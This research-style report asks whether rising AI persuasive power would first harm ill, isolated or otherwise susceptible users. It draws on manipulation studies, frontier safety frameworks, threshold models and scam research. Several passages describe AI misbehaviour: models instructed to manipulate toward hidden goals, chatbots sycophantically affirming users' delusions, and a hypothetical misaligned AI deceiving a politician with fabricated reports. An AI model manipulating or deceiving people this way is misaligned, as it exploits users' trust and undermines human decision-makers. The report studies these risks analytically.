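# Would early persuasive AI capability first show up among the most susceptible users?

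## What exactly is being claimed?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence, especially chatbots, to change what people believe or do. AI companies and regulators treat very strong persuasion as a possible danger because a single chatbot may talk with hundreds of millions of people about politics, money and health. Since some people are easier to influence than others, some writers expect growing persuasive power to show first among users who are ill, isolated, in crisis or otherwise easy to sway. If they are right, harm to these users might give everyone else some warning.

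The question is about as old as the chatbot. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum introduced the first one, ELIZA, in 1966. McGill Office for Science and Society's *A Journey into “AI Psychosis”* recounts that he modeled one of its scripts on a therapist. ELIZA crudely parsed the user's input, then replied with a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or turned the statement into a question. Many users still felt a connection with it. In 1976 Weizenbaum wrote that very brief contact with this simple program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people."

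Weizenbaum's remark was an impression, not a measurement, and by "delusional" he probably meant something milder than a psychiatrist would, that users credited the program with an understanding it did not have. Even so, the episode suggests that a program with almost no ability to persuade can strongly affect some people. ELIZA had no case to argue or goal to pursue, and its users supplied most of the meaning themselves. The remark also counts against the idea that illness or isolation determines who is affected first, because Weizenbaum was writing about ordinary people.

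### Terms

Everyday speech runs together several things that the evidence on this subject keeps apart.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Changing someone's beliefs or actions by communicating with them, by fair means or unfair | A chatbot explains the risks of smoking and a smoker quits |
| Manipulation | Influence that gets round or exploits a person's reasoning instead of engaging it | A chatbot tells a lonely subscriber that nobody else will ever understand them, and they keep paying |
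| Persuasive capability | How much a system can change beliefs or actions when it tries | On instructions to argue for a new tax, a model moves its average listener ten points on a 100-point scale |
| Propensity | How often a system attempts a kind of influence in ordinary use | Without any such instructions, a model plays on the user's guilt in one conversation out of fifty |
| Susceptibility | How little influence it takes to change a given person's belief or action in a given situation | A new widower sends money after one friendly message, while his neighbor ignores twenty |
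| Exposure | How many people meet a source of influence, for how long and how often | Two million people talk to the same chatbot for an hour a day |

Here, a vulnerable user is someone whose condition or circumstances make them more susceptible to persuasion or increase the harm that results if they are persuaded.

This report takes its distinction between manipulation and other persuasion from *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026). In their account, rational persuasion offers facts and reasons, and it succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation circumvents or weakens the listener's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. They hold that the process of manipulation is always harmful, because it fails to respect the person's own deliberation.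 The outcome is harmful only if the manipulation works and the resulting change is bad for the person.

The same study shows why capability and propensity need separate names. The researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. Participants first rated their belief from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the topic with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, while a comparison group read static information cards that leaned the same way. In one version, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics toward a hidden goal. In another, they gave it the hidden goal without steering it toward those tactics, and told it not to deceive or invent misinformation. Afterward, participants rated their belief again and decided whether to back it with commitments, including a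 financial one.

The researchers measured propensity by counting manipulative cues, and what they call efficacy by comparing changes in belief and behavior with those in the card group. The frequency of cues did not consistently predict success. So a model that starts manipulating more often has not necessarily become better at it, and a model that rarely manipulates may still be very good at it when asked. Efficacy is the study's closest measure of persuasive capability, though it mixes fair and unfair influence. The propensity measure is also a little artificial, since an everyday assistant does not normally have a hidden goal.

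Propensity can vary considerably among models of the same period. McGill's article describes a test in which London-based researchers took eight language models through sixteen twelve-turn conversations with a user who voiced delusions. Every model went along with the delusions at least some of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 was the least harmful and Gemini 2.5 Flash the most. The article attributes much of this behavior to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Agreeing with a delusion takes little skill, so these results are better evidence of what the models tend to do than of how well they could change someone's mind.

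### The ordering claim and the warning claim

The claim is that as AI becomes more persuasive, it affects the most susceptible people first. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a 2026 forum essay, makes this claim while arguing that an AI seeking power could recruit human helpers. It takes "AI psychosis" as proof that existing models can already turn some people against their own interests. (The phrase is a popular label, not a diagnosis, for delusions or psychotic episodes that arise or worsen during heavy chatbot use.) The essay grants that the people affected so far are probably more mentally ill than average, but supposes that "as models get smarter more neurotypical people will be susceptible," where "neurotypical" seems to mean people without a mental illness.

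The essay gives cases that support the first half of this claim but no data for the second. It also calls the heads of AI companies the first targets for a scheming AI, but there "first" refers to whom the AI would choose to target. One reader replied that evolution has refined human persuasion for a very long time, so AI might surpass people in mathematics long before it does in persuasion, then partly withdrew the point because language models already argue rather well. The ordering claim is compatible with either view because it concerns who is affected at each level of capability, not how fast capability will grow.

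The claim is empirical only if susceptible people can be identified in advance, by something other than the fact that they were persuaded. If susceptibility just means how little influence it takes to persuade someone, then the most susceptible people are persuaded first by definition, given equal exposure to the same influence, and the claim is useless for prediction. The essay uses mental illness to identify susceptible people. Other candidates are isolation, age, cognitive decline and a recent loss. It is an open question whether people with these traits are persuaded earlier, and whether the same people are persuaded earlier across different topics and kinds of appeal.

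Another reply to the essay says that the people its author has seen fall in love with chatbots were mostly older and about four-fifths female, while most young men the author knows find ChatGPT's default style grating. This evidence is anecdotal, but a chatbot with a different style might draw in different people, which would change who is affected first.

The warning claim is that harm among susceptible people gives usable advance notice of dangerous capability. It has little support without the ordering claim, that susceptible people are affected first, because harm that reaches everyone at once gives no advance notice. But it also requires that the harm come early enough for someone to act on it and that it rise because capability is rising, so the ordering claim can be true while the warning claim is false.

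Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, and one in 10,000 is so susceptible that the present model can draw them into a delusion. That makes 1,000 cases. A year later the same model has 50 million users of the same mix, and there are 5,000 cases. The ordering claim holds throughout, because the model has affected only the most susceptible users. But the fivefold rise comes entirely from greater exposure, since the model is no more persuasive than before. Now suppose the company switches to a model that argues far better but challenges delusional ideas, and cases fall to 500. They fall despite the increase in capability because the new model has a lower propensity to encourage delusions.

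ELIZA also suggests a timing problem. If some people can be swayed by a program that only repeats their own sentences back to them, the first harm will appear at a level of capability far below anything dangerous to the public. That harm would be hard to use as a warning because it would come decades before the wider danger.

### What "dangerous" means in practice

The warning claim also requires a danger to warn of. Companies' and regulators' rules roughly define dangerous persuasion as the power to change what many people, or a few people in important positions, believe and do on matters where severe harm could result. The wording varies, and all of it is tentative.

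Google DeepMind has the most explicit threshold. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "Critical Capability Levels," the points at which a model without added safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, and the current wording comes from version 3.1 of the framework (Google DeepMind, 2026), dated April 17. A model reaches this level when it is manipulative enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" through its exchanges with people, and when this would reasonably result in additional expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI.

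The company labels the level exploratory and says it may change substantially. It does not recommend costlier security for such models because, it argues, manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself. A warning system would also need the harm to be slow, so that people have time to notice it.

Harm to vulnerable users still fits this scheme poorly. Google DeepMind files manipulation under misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model to cause harm. When a chatbot feeds a sick person's delusion, there may be no such actor. Version 3.1 also introduced "Tracked Capability Levels," which catch significant harm at a lower capability than the critical levels do. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes them but criticizes the framework for still relying on the company's internal judgment. The company has set these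 lower levels for weapons of mass destruction and for misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. It has set none for manipulation, although a lower level could catch damage to a susceptible minority.

OpenAI set a threshold for persuasion and later dropped it. In December 2023, it listed persuasion among the four risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. According to the text quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the top grade, "critical," applied to a model that could convince "almost anyone" to act against their own interest. That threshold concerns the most resistant people, whereas the ordering claim is about the most susceptible.

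OpenAI took persuasion off its list of tracked risks in April 2025, when its recent models had already reached "medium" on the scale, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable." OpenAI did not state which of these criteria persuasion fails, though gradual influence on many separate people seems to fit "instantaneous or irremediable" least. The company would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

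Mowshowitz objected that persuasion was now missing even from OpenAI's list of less developed risks for further research. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more neutral. He told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

OpenAI addressed manipulation again in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet Californian and European law. The framework defines the risk as one that stems from "the strategic distortion of human behavior," and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. It sets three tiers of capability each for cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where OpenAI prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. The warning claim therefore matters in practice, because the first evidence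 of a dangerous persuader may come from its users. But the framework's examples are of coordinated campaigns, and its general definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "from a single incident," so harms from separate conversations would be hard to count together.

The 2025 decision appears to stand. When it published the new document, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August it announced a rewrite of that framework, most of which dates from 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) gives two reasons for the rewrite, neither related to persuasion: the cyber capabilities of a coming model, Astra, and another unreleased model's break-in at the AI company Hugging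 Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1) still applied the existing framework, and no heading in its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18) mentions manipulation.

The main text in the European Union is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025. The code is voluntary, and companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the code's safety chapter says providers of the most advanced models must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The definition, in an appendix to the *Safety & Security Chapter* (the Future of Life Institute's online copy), covers strategically distorting the behavior or beliefs of large populations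 or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting.

European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) criticizes this language as too abstract to act on and asks for concrete threats to be named, such as vote suppression. The AI Act itself comes closer to addressing vulnerable users. Akbulut and colleagues point out that its Article 5 bans AI practices that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only where those practices cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 therefore regulates conduct and its results, and does not set a level of capability.

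The Commission was still offering the July 2025 text of the code in September 2026, but work on applying it has progressed. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of signatories has discussed how to define realistic scenarios of manipulation through chatbots, other applications or mass-distributed content, to guide companies' tests. The scenarios the companies choose will determine whether those tests include long private conversations with ill or isolated users.

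## Why might the most susceptible people be affected first?

The claim that the most susceptible people would be affected first rests on reasoning that toxicologists also use. Animals differ in how much of a poison it takes to kill them, so as the dose rises, the most sensitive die first. If people likewise differ in how much influence it takes to change their minds, and AI systems gradually become more influential, those who need the least should be persuaded first.

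### The threshold model

Suppose a single number measures the strength of a source of influence, and each person has a threshold on the same scale. A person is persuaded when the strength exceeds their threshold and is otherwise unaffected. If a chatbot's strength rises from 10 to 20, everyone with a threshold between 10 and 20 is also persuaded. Nobody with a threshold of 30 can be persuaded before somebody with a threshold of 20.

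How fast the cases grow depends on how thresholds vary across the population. The following example is illustrative, since nobody has measured thresholds for AI influence on such a scale. It assumes that thresholds follow a normal distribution, the bell curve that roughly describes people's heights. The standard deviation measures the curve's spread, and about two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average. The share of people who give way is then

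Φ((s − μ) / σ)

where s is the strength of the influence, μ is the average threshold, σ is the standard deviation, and Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

If a chatbot's persuasive strength is 4 standard deviations below the average threshold, about 32 people in a million have thresholds low enough to be persuaded. If its strength rises to 3.5 standard deviations below the average, that number increases sevenfold, to about 233 per million. A person with an average threshold would not notice the change, because the chatbot would still be far too weak to persuade them. Even a survey of a thousand users would probably find no cases at either level.

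The sevenfold figure depends heavily on the normal distribution's thin tails. A logistic distribution with the same average and spread looks similar near the middle but has fatter tails. With that curve, the same change raises cases about two and a half times, from about 710 to 1,750 per million. Most studies recruit people from near the middle, so researchers could hardly tell the two curves apart from the results. The most susceptible people are still affected first under either curve, but the early rise could be steep or fairly mild.

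### A separate vulnerable group

Illness or crisis may lower some people's thresholds so far that they form a group of their own. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that 1% of users belong to a vulnerable group whose average threshold is 3 standard deviations lower than everyone else's, with the same spread. If x is the chatbot's strength, in standard deviations from the other users' average, the share of all users who give way is

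0.99 Φ(x) + 0.01 Φ(x + 3)

When the chatbot's strength is 4 standard deviations below the other users' average, it is only 1 below the vulnerable group's average and persuades about 16% of that group. The result is about 1,620 cases per million users, nearly all of them in the vulnerable group. The same increase of half a standard deviation in strength now only roughly doubles the total, to about 3,320. The table continues the calculation, with cases rounded to the nearest ten.

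| Strength (standard deviations below other users' average threshold) | Vulnerable users who give way, per million users | Other users who give way, per million users | All cases per million users | Share of cases from outside the vulnerable group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,590 | 30 | 1,620 | 2% |
| 3.5 | 3,090 | 230 | 3,320 | 7% |
| 3 | 5,000 | 1,340 | 6,340 | 21% |
| 2.5 | 6,910 | 6,150 | 13,060 | 47% |
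| 2 | 8,410 | 22,520 | 30,940 | 73% |

The vulnerable group has 10,000 members per million users, so it can never account for more cases than that. Growth in cases in the group slows just as cases among other users start to rise quickly. By the time the chatbot's persuasive strength is 2 standard deviations below ordinary users' average resistance, nearly three-quarters of the people it persuades are from outside the group, although it is still far too weak to persuade the average user.

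Greater exposure increases the number of cases without changing the mix of victims. If the chatbot stays at its original strength, 4 standard deviations below the average, but twice as many people from each group use it, cases double from 1,620 to 3,240 and the share from outside the vulnerable group stays at 2%. It would be hard to tell this from the rise to 3,320 that a stronger chatbot causes by counting victims alone. Knowing the victims' circumstances might help, so their mix is a possible warning signal.

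That comparison measures exposure by the number of people who use the chatbot. The effect of more hours per person depends on whether influence accumulates. In a strict threshold model, repeating the same influence has no effect on a person whose threshold exceeds it. But if each conversation builds on earlier ones, extra hours act like stronger influence, and doubling everyone's hours would also change the mix of victims.

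### Equal exposure and stable thresholds

The model holds only if everyone is exposed to the same influence, but exposure varies. A fairly resistant person who talks with a chatbot for six hours a day may be persuaded before a very susceptible person who has never used one. Some people with advanced dementia probably have low thresholds for many kinds of influence but no chatbot account. Persuaders who choose their targets make exposure even more unequal.

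A change in who uses a chatbot can also look like a change in its persuasive power. If lonely and ill people take up a chatbot early and the general public follows, the vulnerable group becomes a smaller share of users. In the example above, if that share fell from 1% to 0.25%, the share of victims from outside the group would rise from 2% to about 7%. The stronger chatbot produced the same shift, but here it would happen without any increase in persuasive power.

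The model also assumes that thresholds stay fixed as influence grows. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that thresholds can change within a few conversations. Participants answered 30 questions on topics such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI advisor that argued for an assigned answer. The first four conversations gave the advisor a track record. In one of the experiments, the advisor argued in the fifth conversation against an answer that the participant had confidently gotten right.

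When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an advisor that had always been right talked 67% of them out of their correct answer, while one that had always been wrong did so with 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. So people became harder to persuade only when they could check what the advisor had told them. A user who asks a chatbot whether their wife is plotting against them, or whether they have made a historic discovery, often can't check the answer.

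A person's threshold can also fall: a bereavement, a manic episode or a few weeks without sleep may leave them far easier to influence than they were a month before. If 1% of people are in such a state at any time, and each episode lasts a month, as many as 12% could pass through it in a year. The vulnerable group would then consist largely of people who are not usually vulnerable, and a list of diagnoses would miss many of them.

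Resistance might grow along with influence. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes a friend of its author who argues that people, unlike software, adapt to new exploits, so society pushes back. Another forum essay, *My brush with superhuman persuasion*, describes an informal test. Its author set up a bet on Manifold, a play-money prediction site, about whether other users could persuade the author to settle it as "yes," and promised to try hard to settle it as "no." The author estimated about an 80% chance of holding out, but gave in after a month of threats, jokes and appeals and about $4,000 in pledges to charity.

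Users who had bet on "no" were campaigning too, so the essay concludes that persuasion is "thermostatic," meaning that each push provokes a push the other way. A commenter objected that with peer pressure each new voice attracts others, and that most advertisements provoke no reaction. The bet is weak evidence because it involved one willing subject and low stakes. It also had an organized opposition, which a private conversation with a chatbot usually lacks.

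### One scale or many?

The argument depends most on the assumption that susceptibility is a single scale, so that a person who gives in easily to one message also gives in easily to others. Participants in Jones and colleagues' first three experiments filled in a questionnaire designed to measure general susceptibility to persuasion, which allowed a partial test. Scores only weakly and inconsistently predicted who gave in. Expertise in the subject did not protect people. Those who scored high on "need for cognition," roughly a liking for effortful thought, resisted best.

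A participant's confidence in the particular answer predicted persuasion more consistently. Among participants who began with the right answer, Jones and colleagues estimate that an AI advisor would persuade 82% of those who were 50% confident and 60% of those who were 90% confident. How easily a person is persuaded can therefore vary from one question to another. The participants were ordinary students and online volunteers, and most of them were persuaded. On a puzzle about balloons or billiard balls, people are persuaded so easily that they don't need to be ill or isolated to be among the first affected.

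This result does not rule out a single scale of susceptibility. The participants were not, as far as anyone knows, psychotic or in crisis, and the questions mattered little to them personally. A questionnaire that fails to rank healthy students might still distinguish them from someone who has not slept for a week and hears messages in the radio. Researchers can also test the idea by comparing the victims of quite different frauds.

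Who is most susceptible also depends on the kind of argument. *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2017) examined how people's beliefs changed after they read arguments on social and political issues. People high in openness to experience responded to balanced and emotional arguments, while agreeable people responded most to factual ones. If susceptibility were a single scale, one group would be easier to persuade with every kind of argument. But the effect was small. Knowing how agreeable a reader was improved the prediction of belief change from factual arguments only from 0.46 to 0.49, on an accuracy score from 0 to 1. And people who began neutral changed their beliefs more readily than entrenched people whatever the kind of argument, which fits a single scale better.

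The model also assumes that growing AI capability means more of one kind of influence. In the comments under *My brush with superhuman persuasion*, its author doubts that AI psychosis belongs on the same scale as persuasion, since other technologies, including radio and the written word, have produced psychosis in people prone to it without "persuading" them in a meaningful sense. If that is right, AI psychosis may affect people with delusions first, while better persuasion, a separate process, reaches other people first. This would weaken the inference in *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* that because mentally ill people are victims today, healthy people will be victims later.

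The objection is convincing where a chatbot merely agrees with a delusion the user already had. It is weaker where the chatbot supplies new false beliefs or talks the user out of doubts, because that is persuasion by any ordinary definition. Bribery and blackmail would change who is affected first. A threat to reveal a secret works best on people with something to hide, who may be healthy, sociable and otherwise hard to fool.

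### A persuader for everyone

If different people are susceptible to different kinds of persuasion, a capable AI might persuade ordinary people without persuading vulnerable people first. A reader commenting on *The Three AI Pills*, an essay about how far AI capabilities will go, argues that any one salesperson, politician or cult leader fails with most people, but "most people are susceptible to someone." The reader concludes that a system with all these persuaders' skills, which could use the right ones on each person, would succeed with most people most of the time.

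Suppose that each of 30 persuaders can win over 8% of people. If a person's chance of falling for one persuader doesn't depend on whether they would fall for the others, a system that could imitate one persuader would win over 8% of people, while imitating 10 would raise that to 57% and imitating all 30 to 92%. But if the same 8% fall for every persuader, imitating all 30 achieves no more than imitating one. The single-scale model assumes this complete overlap, while the rival view requires the overlap to be small.

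The truth probably lies between these extremes, but existing research does not show clearly where. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* reports that individualized messages usually beat generic ones in studies of AI persuasion, which fits the rival view. However, the advantage may be modest. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 participants and 707 political issues, and concluded that current and near-future systems gain more persuasive power from further training and prompting than from personalization. This is evidence against a large gain from matching in short political conversations, but it does not rule out a large gain for a system that has interacted with someone for a year.

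The system would also have to find the right persuader for each person. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests simulating the target, trying many arguments on the simulation and using the best one. Another replies that the speaker matters too, since the same sentence affects people differently when it comes from a large, frightening man, a small child or an AI. An AI that copied a cult leader's speeches might lack much of the cult leader's power. It would also have a limited number of attempts, because a person who has seen through several personas will be wary of the next.

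If the rival view is right, some people would still be persuaded before others, but we would no longer have reason to expect them to be ill, isolated or old. A system that could imitate only one persuader would persuade the 8% who happen to suit that persuader, and most of them might be healthy and well connected. If a later system learned to imitate many persuaders at once, the number of people affected could rise suddenly. The claim that the most susceptible people are affected first is useful when those people have traits that others can recognize in advance, and on the rival view that version of the claim would be false.

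An AI could also persuade ordinary people by earning their trust. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, another forum essay, argues against the usual picture of a persuasive AI as a pushy salesman. It imagines a busy politician whose AI has given excellent advice for months, including a warning about an infrastructure bill that the politician ignored, with damaging results. When the AI falsely reports that a longtime adviser is disloyal, the politician has little reason to check this claim in particular. The AI has also shaped the staff memos and reports that seem to confirm it. The author does not think such a system could, or would need to, convince people that 1 + 1 = 3.

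On this account, the people most at risk are those who rely heavily on an AI because it serves them well, and they may be busy, powerful and healthy. The scenario assumes a system much more capable than today's, with very broad access to a government's information. Still, Jones and colleagues found a modest version of the effect. In their last experiment, where participants always received feedback, participants agreed with AI advisors in 90% of final conversations when the advisors had a perfect record, and in 55% when the advisors had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

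### Could an AI outdo the best cult leaders?

AI could come to persuade ordinary people gradually or suddenly, but both depend on how persuasive it can become. Cult leaders are the usual comparison because they have led some followers to give up their money, families and even lives. Yet each has won over only a small part of the public. If no one can be more persuasive than they are, an AI may never persuade many people beyond the susceptible.

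Zvi Mowshowitz finds such a limit implausible. In *The Three AI Pills* (2026), he argues that an advanced AI could combine the skills of many human persuaders with faster thought and far more information, including every small reaction of its target. He responds to the objection that persuasion depends on social context by arguing that other factors also matter when humans persuade, and that an AI could arrange a favorable context. If the task needed a human presence, the AI could tell a person what to say through an earpiece. He also warns that the existence of an upper limit would not mean humans are already near it.

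Part of the disagreement is about what "super-persuasion" means. One commenter on the essay rejected the idea for a year and a half because they took it to mean ordinary talk that makes everyone agree, but changed position after learning that others included deception, bribery and blackmail. A system could easily persuade better than any human and still fail with many people, so evidence that some people cannot be persuaded does not settle the question.

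The historical evidence is mixed. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* cites Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte as proof that one person can gain enormous power over others, and argues that they weren't merely lucky, because most such figures pursued power deliberately. An AI could also back many human allies at once and concentrate on those who made progress. But the essay concedes that religions have grown mostly through births, conquest and official adoption, because adults already hold competing beliefs and are hard to convert. A commenter adds that Charles Manson, who led a murderous commune in California in the 1960s, relied on drugs and power games as well as argument. An AI would need substitutes for these, or human helpers.

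*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than human experts in written conversations. According to Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, the four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems won even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them in advance, practiced for hours and competed for £1,000 bonuses. After coaching, the experts could match an AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length.

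The result makes it hard to argue that humans are at the limit of persuasion by text. It is less informative about cult leaders, because the AI's advantage came from supplying more information faster, whereas a cult leader's influence depends more on belonging, dependence and years of contact. An AI might have advantages there too, since it never tires and can talk to a lonely person every night, but a contest over policy issues and donations does not test them.

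People also disagree about whether newer systems are getting better at persuasion. A skeptical commenter on *The Three AI Pills* sees no progress since about late 2024, and reads one study as showing that Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o were more persuasive than the later Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The commenter thinks developers cannot train for persuasion because they have no scalable way to score it. A reader of *My brush with superhuman persuasion* suggests that a company could train a system on real sales to a large population of users. If so, a lack of effort may have held progress back more than any natural limit. A newer model might also score lower because its developer trained it to be less pushy, which would be a change in propensity.

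In the threshold model, if AI never became more persuasive than the best human persuaders, susceptible people would be the only ones affected, not just the first. That could still be many people. Suppose a gifted cult leader's strength is 3 standard deviations below the average threshold in the single bell curve, enough to persuade about 1,350 people in a million. A leader who meets 10,000 people in a lifetime would persuade about 13 of them. A chatbot of the same strength with 500 million users would persuade about 675,000.

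## Who falls for scams, and why?

A scammer has to make a stranger believe something false and act on it, usually by paying. Scammers try this on millions of people every year, so fraud is a good place to look for people who are generally easy to influence. If susceptibility were one stable trait, researchers should be able to describe the typical victim, and the same people should fall for quite different scams.

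Psychologists have not found a typical victim. *The scams among us* (Hanoch and Wood, 2021) reviewed the research and reported mixed results for age and for personality traits such as willingness to take risks. It added that researchers knew even less about how the type of scam affects who falls for it.

### Different scams, different victims

The type of scam matters a great deal. *Does One Size Fit All?* (DeLiema, Li and colleagues, 2022), a brief for the FINRA Foundation, an American investor-education charity, reports a survey of 1,375 people in the United States and Canada who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organization. About 650 had ignored the scammer, for example by hanging up. Another 719 had responded, and 307 of these lost money. The median loss was $650. Everyone in the sample had encountered a scam, so lack of exposure can't explain why some people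 lost nothing.

The researchers compared four types of scam. Only six people had lost money to phishing, in which the scammer poses as a trusted organization to get personal information, so the analysis of losses covers the other three.

| Type of scam | More likely to lose money | Less likely to lose money |
|---|---|---|
| Promised reward (fake investments, lotteries, romances) | Men; higher earners; people with a college education; people who could not raise $2,000 in a month; people who thought the source seemed official; people who chose not to discuss the offer | Married people; people who had heard of the scam; people with high financial literacy |
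| Threat (bogus tax demands, tech support) | Lonely people; people who thought the source seemed official; people who rated themselves good with money; people with nobody to consult | People who had heard of the scam |
| False sale (goods that do not exist or differ from the description) | Lonely people; people who thought the source seemed official; people with nobody to consult | People whom someone had tried to stop |

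The well-paid, educated man who loses money to a fake investment is nearly the opposite of the popular picture of a victim. A lack of savings even worked in both directions: it raised the risk of losing money to a promised reward but lowered the chance of responding to a threat. (The brief contradicts itself on whether financial literacy helped against threats, so the table leaves that out.)

Three factors recurred across most types of scam: loneliness, not having heard of the scam, and thinking the source seemed official. Only loneliness is a fairly lasting trait. Someone can learn about a scam from one news story, and the scammer partly creates the official look. The survey also took place after the scams. People who had lost money had a reason to remember the caller as convincing, and the loss may have made some of them withdraw from others.

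Knowledge is the factor with the best evidence of a causal effect. DeLiema and colleagues found that having heard of a particular scam reduced vulnerability by up to 86%. *A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment that randomly assigned older people who had paid mail scammers to receive one warning letter, a letter followed by five more mailings, or nothing. The campaign reduced repeat victimization, which suggests that susceptibility to scams is not a very stable trait.

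### How much personal traits explain

A factor can affect the risk of being scammed and still be a poor predictor of whether any one person will be. For *Psychological, social, and health-related factors predict risk for financial exploitation*, Yang, Hackett and colleagues (2025) ran three online surveys with 1,918 people in all. The first two covered people aged 50 and over, with 680 in and around Philadelphia and 305 across Pennsylvania. The third covered 933 adults of all ages across the United States, and its main analysis used 844 of them. Participants answered 30 questions about the past year, such as whether someone had overcharged them for work done badly or not at all.

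The researchers report effect sizes as f², the ratio of the variation a factor explains to the variation left unexplained. By convention, 0.02 is small, 0.15 medium and 0.35 large.

| Factor linked to more reported exploitation | f², Philadelphia area, 50 and over | f², United States, all ages |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported cognitive decline | 0.030 | 0.087 |
| Self-rated persuadability | 0.036 | 0.057 |
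| Trouble noticing signs of untrustworthiness | 0.011 | 0.035 |
| Worse physical health | 0.022 | 0.015 |
| Less social support | 0.010 | 0.011 |

The largest of these, 0.087, means that cognitive decline accounted for about 8% of the variation that the other variables left unexplained. Social support accounted for about 1%. Participants also played hypothetical money games, and those who would give more money to a stranger did not report significantly more exploitation.

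Even the small effects may be overestimates. One item on the persuadability scale is whether your family thinks you are an easy target for scammers, and someone who has just lost money to a scammer might well say yes. The exploitation questions also cover unexplained disappearances of money or possessions, which need not involve persuasion.

The researchers found larger effects only on a second scale, which they added to the third survey. On that scale, poor mental health had an effect size (f²) of 0.248. But its questions cover things like anxiety over financial decisions, so people with poor mental health would probably score higher even if nobody had ever cheated them. The two scales correlated at only 0.33. When the researchers used each scale to sort people into no, low or high risk, 420 of the 933 were in the same category on both.

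Combinations of traits did no better. In the Pennsylvania survey, persuadability was more strongly associated with exploitation among people of lower socioeconomic status, but in the national survey the association was stronger among people of higher status.

### Cognitive decline

The evidence for a recognizable group of susceptible people is stronger in old age, where researchers have tracked the same people for years. Patricia Boyle and colleagues at the Rush Alzheimer's Disease Center in Chicago gave 935 older adults without dementia a questionnaire on scam awareness. The five questions covered openness to sales pitches, interest in risky investments, and awareness that older people are more vulnerable to scams, according to McKnight's Senior Living. Over about six years, 16.1% developed Alzheimer's dementia (Physician's Weekly, 2019). *Scam Awareness Related to Incident Alzheimer Dementia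 and Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2019) linked low awareness to a 56% higher risk of Alzheimer's dementia and a 47% higher risk of mild cognitive impairment, a milder decline that often comes before dementia.

Boyle suggested, in Rush University's account of the work, that reduced scam awareness may be a very early sign of the disease, well before anyone can recognize the cognitive symptoms. The earlier *Poor Decision Making Is a Consequence of Cognitive Decline among Older Persons* found that people without dementia whose thinking had declined faster scored as more susceptible to scams on a questionnaire. A person can therefore become easier to deceive before being diagnosed.

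This does not make scam awareness a good test of whether an individual will develop dementia. For illustration, if half the participants had low awareness and a 56% higher risk than the other half, roughly 20% of the low-awareness half would develop dementia, compared with 13% of the others. Four out of five people with low awareness would not. 2 Minute Medicine's *Poor scam awareness may be associated with increased risk of dementia* adds that the researchers had not checked their measure against actual victimization.

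A later experiment at the same center partly did so. In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) staged a scam on 644 older adults with an average age of 86. They invented a "US Retirement Protection Task Force," sent letters and emails about suspicious activity on people's benefit files, and had a live agent phone everyone up to twice. About two-thirds neither answered nor called in. Another 97 engaged but were skeptical, and 106, or 16.4% of the whole sample, went along with the agent. Nearly three-quarters of those 106 gave personal information.

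People who went along scored lower on scam awareness than the other two groups, and lower on financial literacy than the skeptics. The groups did not differ significantly in age, loneliness, trust, symptoms of depression or past victimization. When the researchers left out people with dementia, only the difference in scam awareness remained significant.

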